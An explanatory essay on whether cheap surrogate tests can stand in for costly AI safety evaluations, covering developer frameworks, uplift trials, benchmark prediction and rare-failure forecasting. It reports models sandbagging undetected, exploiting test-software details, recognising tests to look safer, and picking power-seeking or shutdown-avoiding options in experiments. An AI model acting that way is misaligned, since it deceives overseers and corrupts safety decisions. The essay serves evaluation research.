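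This approach is harder to use for dangerous capabilities. It usually requires an existing bank of questions with known difficulties, and *Knowing When to Stop* warns that evaluators may not have one for new or safety-critical tasks. If every model so far has failed a task, their results show that it is hard but not how hard. PACE can't use such a task either, because results that are the same for every model don't correlate with anything. The formula above also gives each model a single ability, θ, so it predicts the same results for two models with the same θ, even if one has had extra training in virology.

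For agents, shortening the test also saves less money than replacing it with a cheaper one. If an evaluator could cut SWE-bench Verified by 90%, the remaining 50 tasks would still cost about $60. But they would be real agent tasks, so the evaluator wouldn't have to assume that scores on visual puzzles continue to track coding skill.

### Cheap tests in safety decisions

AI developers already use cheap tests to decide how much further testing a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets this out most explicitly, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, while a Critical one could, among other things, help experts develop highly dangerous new ones.

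Before release, every model the framework covers goes through *scalable evaluations*, automated tests that "measure proxies" for whether the model has reached one of these levels. For each test, OpenAI sets an *indicative threshold* in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached the level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for a *deep dive*, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, so a cheap test that is wrongly reassuring can prevent an expensive deep dive.

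OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under Californian and EU law, adds that some of the tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has.

The framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. The company was still applying the April 2025 framework in September.

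Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had a similar screening stage, a preliminary assessment that came before a comprehensive one. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, is organised around periodic Risk Reports instead. Its table of contents no longer lists the two assessments, though Anthropic may still screen models in this way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four cheap tests of laboratory knowledge that the company used to decide whether to treat Astra as High in biology.

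| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% (80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48% | 63% |

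OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra exceeds the threshold on the tacit knowledge test only with this adjustment. With it, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, although OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution and says laboratory studies may change this conclusion.

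PACE bases its predictions on 14 models with known results on both the cheap and the expensive test. For these thresholds, OpenAI instead compares Astra with human experts, and a score above that of most experts doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice at a laboratory bench. Predicting that would require several models that had been through both these tests and an uplift trial. With each trial costing as much as the $1.9 million one, the number of such models will remain tiny.

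The thresholds for Critical capability depend even more on judgement. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, such as predicting how single mutations affect a protein's function. It based three of the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set. Astra fell short of all four thresholds.

A low score can also have other causes. OpenAI is retiring a test in which a model has to pick out proteins that bind to a target. Astra scored 0% on it, and an earlier, generally weaker model scored 7.6%. Some versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many correct answers there were. The system card also reports that, in experiments that pushed Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without being detected, a problem that doesn't arise with an insurer's valuation model, even one that is wrong.

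In cybersecurity, OpenAI went on to more expensive tests. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included these flaws, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra then found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. The expert tests were needed for more than confirmation, because a benchmark on which a model scores 100% can't measure how far its ability exceeds the hardest question.

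### Error near a danger threshold

Studies of these surrogates mostly report mean errors and rank correlations, but a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know how often the surrogate wrongly puts a model below the threshold.

Rank correlation does not measure whether a surrogate puts models on the correct side of the threshold. A surrogate that scored every model ten points too low would rank them all correctly, giving a rank correlation of 1, but would clear every dangerous model whose true score was less than ten points above the threshold.

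The mean error is more useful, but only with an assumption about how the errors are distributed. None of PACE's four benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, but suppose one did, and that PACE's errors on it were normally distributed and as large as on GAIA. If the threshold were 60% and PACE predicted 55%, the true score would have about a 24% chance of being 60% or more. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would have to run the full evaluation whenever the prediction was above about 43%. Fourteen errors are too few to show whether such large ones are as rare as a normal distribution implies. In the British working party's annuity example, the largest errors were 10 to 16 times the typical one.

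OpenAI's framework rightly calls for tests with "high precision and high recall", where precision is the share of flagged models that have the capability, and recall is the share of models with the capability that get flagged. Measuring recall requires deep dives on models that the cheap tests have cleared, because a developer that investigates only high-scoring models will find false alarms but not misses. The framework provides for periodic deep dives to validate the cheap tests, and these could reveal some misses if they include low-scoring models.

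Even then, there are very few dangerous models to learn from. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical in cybersecurity. A surrogate that flagged five out of five dangerous models could still have a true miss rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one in 20, it would have to flag 59 out of 59. These figures hold only if future models resemble the ones already tested, which is least likely for a new model more capable than all of them.

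## Do these predictions hold for a new, stronger model?

Song and colleagues tested PACE by leaving out one of 14 models at a time, which is easier than predicting a new release. For example, when they left out Claude Opus 4.5, the fitting set still contained its successor, Opus 4.6. On release day, an evaluator can fit PACE only to older models, most of which are weaker. Song and colleagues warn that PACE's error may grow when a new model falls outside the range of the fitted ones or was trained in a substantially different way.

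A prediction can fail because the new model is more capable. It can also fail because the test no longer tracks the harm it stands in for, or because the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

### Fitted to weak models, tested on strong ones

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. In one experiment, they fitted each method to a random three-quarters of the models and tested it on the rest. In the other, they fitted it to the weakest half and tested it on the strongest 30%, to measure how well it worked on stronger models. The table gives average errors in percentage points for some of the methods.

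| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso regression | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Predictions corrected with the sampled answers | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

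The plain average ignores the older models, so it works equally well for weak and strong models. Regression on the best of 10,000 samples was the most accurate method for similar models. For stronger models, its error was nearly three times that of the plain average, and it was less accurate on all 19 benchmarks. Using more questions barely improved the regressions.

One likely reason is that regression pulls unusual results towards the average. Suppose the older models' true scores average 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A sample of 50 questions adds noise of about 7 points, so part of any very high score is probably luck, and the best prediction is about two-thirds of the way from 45% to the sample score. If a new model answers 90% of the sample correctly, the regression predicts about 75%. This correction is sensible for another model from the same population, but if the new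 model's true score is 90%, the prediction is about 15 points too low.

Noise can't explain all of the error. With 200 questions, the noise would halve and the prediction would rise to about 85%, yet the measured errors stayed at 11 points or more. The weights probably cause much of the remaining error, because a question that separates weak models well may not separate strong models if they all answer it correctly.

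Item response theory did much better, though still slightly worse than the plain average. Only the method in the last row beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It predicts the new model's answers to the questions the model wasn't asked, then uses the real answers to correct the predictions' average error. It beat the plain average by 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones.

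Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely a new model's successes and failures match those of the older ones. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, that is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. Methods that learned from older models tended to have larger errors on less similar new ones. The researchers call this negative correlation between similarity and error strong, and it appeared for almost every method except the plain average. For regression on a random sample, the correlation was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

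This experiment is harder than predicting a typical new release, because it leaves a gap between the fitted models and the tested ones, whereas an evaluator could fit to last month's best model. But it is easier than PACE's task in one way, since every method used real questions from the benchmark it was predicting.

### Predicting later releases

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested predictions under conditions closer to those an evaluator faces. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and found that two underlying factors explain over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. Their method, BenchPress, uses this pattern to predict a model's missing scores from a few known ones. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, they fitted BenchPress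 only to models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The figures for five and ten known scores make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because the known scores count as predictions with no error. For a model with 25 public scores, ten of them known, the median of the 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 errors on scores that were actually predicted. The figure for a single known score, 9.2 points, is barely affected, so it is the most informative of the three.

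Zeng and Papailiopoulos also left the newest models out of this test, although they had scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They reasoned that predicting these scores would use almost the entire table, so it would not be a truly historical test. But an evaluator also has the entire table on the day a new model is released, and would most like to know how well the method works in that situation.

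*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests, on more recent models, whether the way a model solves easy tasks reveals how it will do on hard ones. The study concerns benchmarks on which new models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer separate them. The researchers fitted each prediction method to seven or eight models from one half-year and predicted the abilities of eight models from the next. The methods used only correct solutions to tasks that the three best older models had all solved. The researchers measured each model's true ability on the remaining, harder tasks, using the item response theory scale.

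The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares solutions from two models and decides which shows more ability. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its typical (root mean square) error was about 0.5 units of ability. Methods that scored one solution at a time, or used features such as its length, had errors of 0.9 to 1.0. Predicting that every new model would equal the average older one gave an error of 1.2, but this is a weak baseline because it assumes no progress.

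Pairwise judging was also the only method whose error did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the best old one. In coding, it beat the no-progress prediction for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that some surrogate predictions can still work for more capable models.

These predictions can still fail when models start to work in a new way. The first wave of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, came out in early 2025. The researchers repeated their test for that period, fitting pairwise judging to models from late 2024. The method placed five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low in mathematics. On a task with a discrimination of 1, an error of that size means predicting a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 89% to 95%. For three ordinary models from the same half-year,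 the typical error was still about 0.5 units.

Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the squared error on the reasoning models, so the unfamiliar text explains only part of the failure. Pairwise judging failed to beat the no-progress prediction in four of ten mathematics and science tests going back to early 2024. An evaluator in January 2025 would have had no record of failure on reasoning models. The error made the new models look less capable than they were.

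### How late a test notices

A surrogate that scores new models too low will also notice a dangerous one too late. Suppose we measure ability by the length of task a model can complete, and this length doubles every T months. An estimate that is too low by a factor of k then makes the evaluator late by

T × log₂k months.

With a doubling time of seven months, estimating half the true length costs seven months, and estimating a quarter of it costs 14.

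The simulations by Bova show how a tight budget can cause such a lag. They assume that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, based on METR's data up to early 2025. In the same data, Bova finds that the cost of running a task about doubles when the time a human needs for it doubles. A full evaluation covers tasks that the model completes between 10% and 90% of the time. An evaluator without enough money drops the hardest tasks first. The simulated danger threshold is a task length of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 290 hours.

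Suppose a full evaluation covers tasks from one hour to 256 hours, spread evenly over those eight doublings in length, and the model completes half of the 16-hour tasks. The longest tasks take most of the money. Half the budget still pays for tasks up to about 128 hours long, and a tenth pays for tasks up to about 26 hours, so even the smaller budget covers the 16-hour tasks.

The effect of leaving out tasks depends on how the evaluator scores the rest. Bova's version of current practice adds up success rates, with more weight on harder tasks. Suppose there are five levels of difficulty, worth one to five points, and a danger threshold of eight points. If the budget doesn't cover the two hardest levels, no model can cross the threshold, because the highest possible score is six. In the simulations, smaller budgets delayed detection under this kind of scoring and made it increasingly likely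 that detection would never happen. Bova's figures for the delay include only runs where detection eventually occurred, so they understate the problem.

METR's method instead fits a curve to success rates at different task lengths and uses it to estimate the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This method showed no such lag in the simulations, even with large budget cuts, and Bova recommends it. But the simulated models all follow exactly the type of curve that the method fits, with the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data varied considerably. The method was therefore extrapolating with the right formula, like the surrogate that used a put struck at 100, but real models may not follow that formula.

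METR's later measurements also show faster growth than Bova assumed, so a model now gets further past a threshold during a delay of the same length.

### The same model in new situations

A surrogate can encounter unfamiliar cases even when the AI model has not changed. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) give an example in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*. They simulated 17 agents on a circle. At each step, every agent read a description of where the others were and chose to move forward, stay or move back. One run of 100 steps took 1,700 calls to a language model. To avoid these calls, the researchers fitted surrogates that predict the probability of each action from numbers describing the others' positions.

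The researchers described the positions to the language model in three ways, as a short numerical summary and as two kinds of histogram, and built a surrogate for each. All three surrogates predicted the model's responses well in artificial arrangements kept out of the fitting set. In a running group, however, every action changes what the other agents see next, and the group moves into arrangements that nobody designed. The researchers found that the fitting set lacked similar arrangements for both histogram surrogates, so they stopped work on those two before trying them on new runs.

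The surrogate for the numerical summary had adequate coverage, but in some states taken from real runs it predicted that agents would stay where they were when the language model moved them. A sudden change in the model's behaviour may be the reason. When the other agents formed two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, the model mostly kept an agent still, but a 2% imbalance between the groups was enough to make it move the agent. A surrogate that treated nearly symmetrical arrangements like symmetrical ones would make this mistake.

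Ezaki and colleagues revised the surrogate to tell these cases apart, froze it and compared it with 44 new runs of the language model. On average, it predicted the agents' actions and how closely they ended up aligned better than before, though its predictions of some individual outcomes did not improve. The researchers could make this correction because they had queried the language model on states taken from real runs. The original test on held-back artificial cases had not revealed the problem.

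Test questions also go out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examines how well an unchanged model's results on older questions predict its results on newer ones. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with dated problems, the error in predicting the next month's score was more than twice as large with a 12-month-old evaluation as with a one-month-old one. An evaluator therefore has to keep running the full evaluation on new questions, even between model releases.

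### From a test score to harm

Even if a surrogate predicted a new model's biology scores perfectly, an evaluator would still need to know how well those scores reflect what people can do with the model's help. In early 2026, two studies that tried to measure this help produced very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and coding tasks at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. The study describes them as 4.16 times as accurate with AI, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, which asked for long-form answers about virology.

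The trial by Hong and colleagues put 153 novices in a real laboratory, where AI helped much less.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digital biology tasks | over 17% | about 5% | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Completing the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells in culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | Success rate 1.25 times as high (P = 0.059) |
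| A typical laboratory task, estimated from all five | – | – | Success rate 1.42 times as high (0.74 to 2.62) |

The odds ratio for cell culture was about 1.8, less than half that for the digital tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated the last row after the trial, using a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who completed the step was larger with AI than without it.

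The trial found no significant difference in the core sequence, but this is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasts were a surrogate for the trial, and they were too high for both groups.

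The trial also can't provide a surrogate with a data point for any single model, because participants could switch freely between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The newest of these models is now more than a year old.

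Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. If so, benchmarks exaggerate what an untrained novice can do with AI. Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In that case, the trial would underestimate what a more practised novice could do. Both explanations may be true, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case from frontier models.

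The two studies used different tasks and different participants, so the difference between their results does not isolate the gap between digital and laboratory gains either. Still, the difference is large enough that an evaluator could not safely use a fixed formula to predict a gain at the laboratory bench from a gain on digital tasks.

Estimating risk takes more than a good estimate of laboratory uplift, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper defines risk modelling as setting out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm and then estimating how likely and how severe each path is. On this view, a capability score is an input to a risk model, and the output should be in units of harm and likelihood. The paper finds that public estimates of AI risk mostly stop at capabilities and leave out factors such as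 how attackers behave and which targets they choose.

A test score for one step towards a harm can be a poor guide to how much AI raises the risk of the harm itself. Suppose an attacker must complete four steps, and AI makes success at each 40% more likely. The harm then becomes about 3.8 times as likely (1.4⁴), while a test of any one step would show an increase of only 40%. If one of the four steps is impossible with or without AI, the increase in the other three makes no difference. The steps may also depend on each other, because someone skilled enough to complete one is more likely to complete the next. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for tending to neglect such dependencies. They list "validated mappings from lab capability evaluations to real-world risk" among the work still to be done.

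### Models that react to the test

An AI model, unlike an insurer's liabilities, may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, because it recognises the test or because its developer trained it with the test in mind.

If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, running more tests will not correct the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real uses, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in all of those. The measured rate will be about one in 10,000, and further tests will make the evaluator more confident in that wrong figure. A surrogate fitted to these results will also underestimate the real rate. The relationship between cheap and expensive tests could also change from one model to the next. If short, artificial questions are easier to recognise as tests than long, realistic tasks, a model that is better at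 recognising tests will look safer on the short questions without being any safer.

In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when researchers pushed it to, but the experiments don't show how often a model does so without such pressure.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. It reports that evaluators can use item response theory to detect naive sandbagging (crude, deliberate underperformance) and to tell when a company has replaced the model behind its API.

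The theory makes this possible because it predicts a pattern of answers as well as a total score. If every question has a discrimination of 1, a model that solves half of the questions at difficulty 2 should solve 98% of those at difficulty −2. It should usually miss at most one of 20 such questions. If it misses ten, its low total probably doesn't reflect its ability. A broken test could produce the same pattern, so the evaluator would still have to look at the answers.

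The same work finds that about ten questions, chosen as the test goes along, are enough to estimate the full score on several of the benchmarks, which cuts the cost by 97% to 99%. But an auditor will find it much harder to spot an odd pattern in ten answers than in several hundred. Even if the short test estimates the score well, an evaluator may therefore need to run the full one occasionally to check the model's honesty.

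Developers can also weaken a surrogate by training towards it, even if the model isn't deceptive. Suppose that, among past models, every ten-point gain on a cheap test came with a six-point gain on an expensive one, because general improvements raised both. A developer then trains a model specifically for the cheap test. Its score rises by ten points on that test and by one on the expensive test, but the surrogate still predicts a six-point gain. shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that this usually happens to benchmarks. People look for the easiest way to raise the score, which has repeatedly turned out to be something other than the skill in the benchmark's name. The essay draws on experience and does not measure the size of the effect.

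In capability tests used for marketing, this kind of training makes a model look better than it is. In safety tests, a developer wants a high score for refusing harmful requests and a low score for being able to help make a weapon. Training towards either score without an equal change in real behaviour would make the model look safer than it is. An insurer could create a milder version of this problem if it chose investments to minimise the capital requirement calculated by its surrogate, because it would tend to pick investments whose risk the surrogate underestimates.

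In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose evening out such preparation by giving every model the same training on a benchmark before testing it. Benchmarks often rank the same models in different orders. The added training brings these rankings closer together, which suggests that unequal preparation caused some of the disagreement.

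For dangerous capabilities, a model's ability after extra training may matter more than its ability before, because anyone who obtains the weights could train it further. The method would not work for a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, since the training would teach every model to pass. It would also cost more, because the evaluator would have to train each model as well as test it, and the evaluator would need the developer's cooperation to train a closed model.

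## Can rare AI failures be forecast from tests too small to contain them?

A safety test is far smaller than the deployment, even if it uses the exact model to be released and the same kinds of queries that model will receive. The test often has hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. If it finds no failures, it only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on variations of school maths problems, with a million evaluations each. Where a model made no mistakes, its failure rate could still have been as high as 5.3 in a million, at 99% confidence. At that rate, it would fail about 5,300 times in a billion uses.

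Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each query came to causing a failure in a test too small to contain one. They then use the queries that came closest to predict what will happen with many more queries. Engineers do much the same when they estimate the height of a one-in-1,000-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

### Measuring near misses

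The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that it makes a model produce a specified behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer the hundredth time. A single response shows only whether the query worked that time. The elicitation probability distinguishes a query that works once in 100 attempts from one that works once in a billion.

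In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, they used a version of Claude without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries that might draw out the answer, and removed any that gave the answer away. They then measured the probability that the tested model would reply with one fixed sentence containing a key fact. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a single pass through the model gives the exact probability of that sentence, even if it is one in a billion.

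The fixed sentence is itself a surrogate for harmful help in general. Jones and colleagues note that it misses responses that state the same fact in other words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treat relying on such hand-written answers as a limitation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query and counted those containing a key word.

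They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms.

| Elicitation probability | Score ψ |
|---|---|
| One in a million | −2.6 |
| 1% | −1.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 |
| 37% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

A straight line fitted to the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 100%. Fitting the line to the score avoids this, because the score has no upper limit and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

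### Three kinds of tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Averages of many independent results usually tend towards a normal distribution, and a similar theorem covers maxima. If the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum converges as the sample grows, the limit must be one of three types.

The same three types describe the tail above a high threshold. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the usual formula. Among the cases above the threshold, the share that exceed it by more than *y* is approximately

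(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ, the *tail index*, determines the type of tail. If ξ is negative, the values have a maximum. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and extreme values can be very large. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ), the *Gumbel* type, which includes the tails of normal and exponential distributions.

The table gives the height above the threshold, in units of σ, of values that are much rarer than the threshold itself.

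| | ξ = −0.3 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times rarer | 2.9 | 6.9 | 23 |
| A million times rarer | 3.3 | 14 | 207 |

The three tails look fairly similar near the threshold, where a small test has its data, but a million times further out, the highest figure is more than 60 times the lowest.

### From ten scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, which implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by about the same amount. Their forecast takes five steps.

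1. They measure the elicitation probabilities of *m* test queries, usually between 100 and 1,000.
2. They convert these to scores and keep the ten highest.
3. They estimate how rare each of the ten is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as one that a share of 1/1,001 of queries would reach, the next as 2/1,001, and so on.
4. They fit a straight line, log(share) = *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten points by least squares.
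5. To forecast the highest score among *n* queries, they find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/*n*, and convert it back to a probability with *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line on which the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
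| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

No query in the test worked much more than 1% of the time, but extending the line gives a predicted success rate of about 20% for the most effective of 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this extrapolation to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

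The theory doesn't prove that the tail must be of the Gumbel type, and Jones and colleagues don't say that it does. They support this assumption partly by analogy. When developers train language models, the logarithm of average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. Searching through more queries for the most effective one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but most of the support for it has to come from experiments.

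The same line also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one failure if each query gets a single response. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit one. If each of 100,000 queries had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, it would be 63%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

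Jones and colleagues compared their method with a *log-normal* fit, which assumes the scores are normally distributed and estimates that distribution from all the scores, not just the top ten. The table gives mean absolute errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
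| Share of queries above a chosen level, harmful key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned action | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that cause a misaligned action | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better in every row, but a mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as the mean error of 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

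Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, because the models almost never gave the exact sentence. The average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The experiment with sampled responses is closer to what a developer needs to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 queries many times each, and the mean error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. When the highest elicitation probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time.

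Sampling noise may make this result look somewhat better than it is. If 10,000 queries each had a true elicitation probability of 1%, and the model answered each one 100 times, the highest measured rate would be about 6% or 7% by chance alone. Both the forecasts and the "true" values they were compared with came from samples of this kind, so both are probably too high.

Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the mean error for the harmful sentence from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top tenth of the sample, which is too large a share to represent the tail well. The log-normal fit barely improved, since the extra queries mostly added information about the middle of the distribution. Least squares had the same weakness when analysts fitted insurance surrogates to typical scenarios.

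In a safety test, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The line underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A forecast ten times too low has the same log error as one ten times too high, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure that weights underestimates and overestimates differently, by an adjustable amount.

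To test forecasts of misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that included an option to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of choosing that option was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the error was 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the log-normal fit. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the log-normal fit had the slightly smaller absolute error, 0.06 against 0.07. They caution that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in a more open-ended task.

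Inaccurate forecasts can still improve decisions. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack queries and an expensive one that could write fewer, better queries for the same money. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

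### Longer forecasts and different queries

Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a longer forecast would take millions or billions of queries. They think the method could extend that far, since this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but that seems optimistic. Even if the tail is exactly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores is typically wrong by about a third to a half, and the resulting error grows with every further factor of ten.

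Suppose the most effective of 1,000 test queries produces the failure five times in a million, which corresponds to a score of −2.5, and the fitted line rises by 0.2 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast for the most effective of a billion queries is then 2.5%. If the true rise is 0.1, the correct figure is 0.1%, and if it is 0.3, the correct figure is 13%.

Ten scores are also too few to show which type of tail they come from. In large samples, an estimate of the tail index ξ from *n* values above the threshold has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√*n*. With ten values and a true ξ of zero, the formula gives roughly 0.3, which is the distance between neighbouring columns in the table of tails. Zhou calculates that showing a difference of 0.1 between two models' tail indices would take about 1,570 values above the threshold from each model.

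Zhou's own experiments show how easily a smaller sample can mislead. In one, Zhou measured the toxicity of a small language model's replies to 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise added to the model's input. The noise seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

The choice of scale can also create a heavy tail that isn't there. Zhou's toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1, and many of the worst replies scored just below 1. When these scores were fitted directly, the four models tested appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ around 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without limits, ξ was between about −0.2 and 0. Jones and colleagues avoid the upper limit by using ψ, but a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another, so the success of their forecasts depends on the choice of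 ψ.

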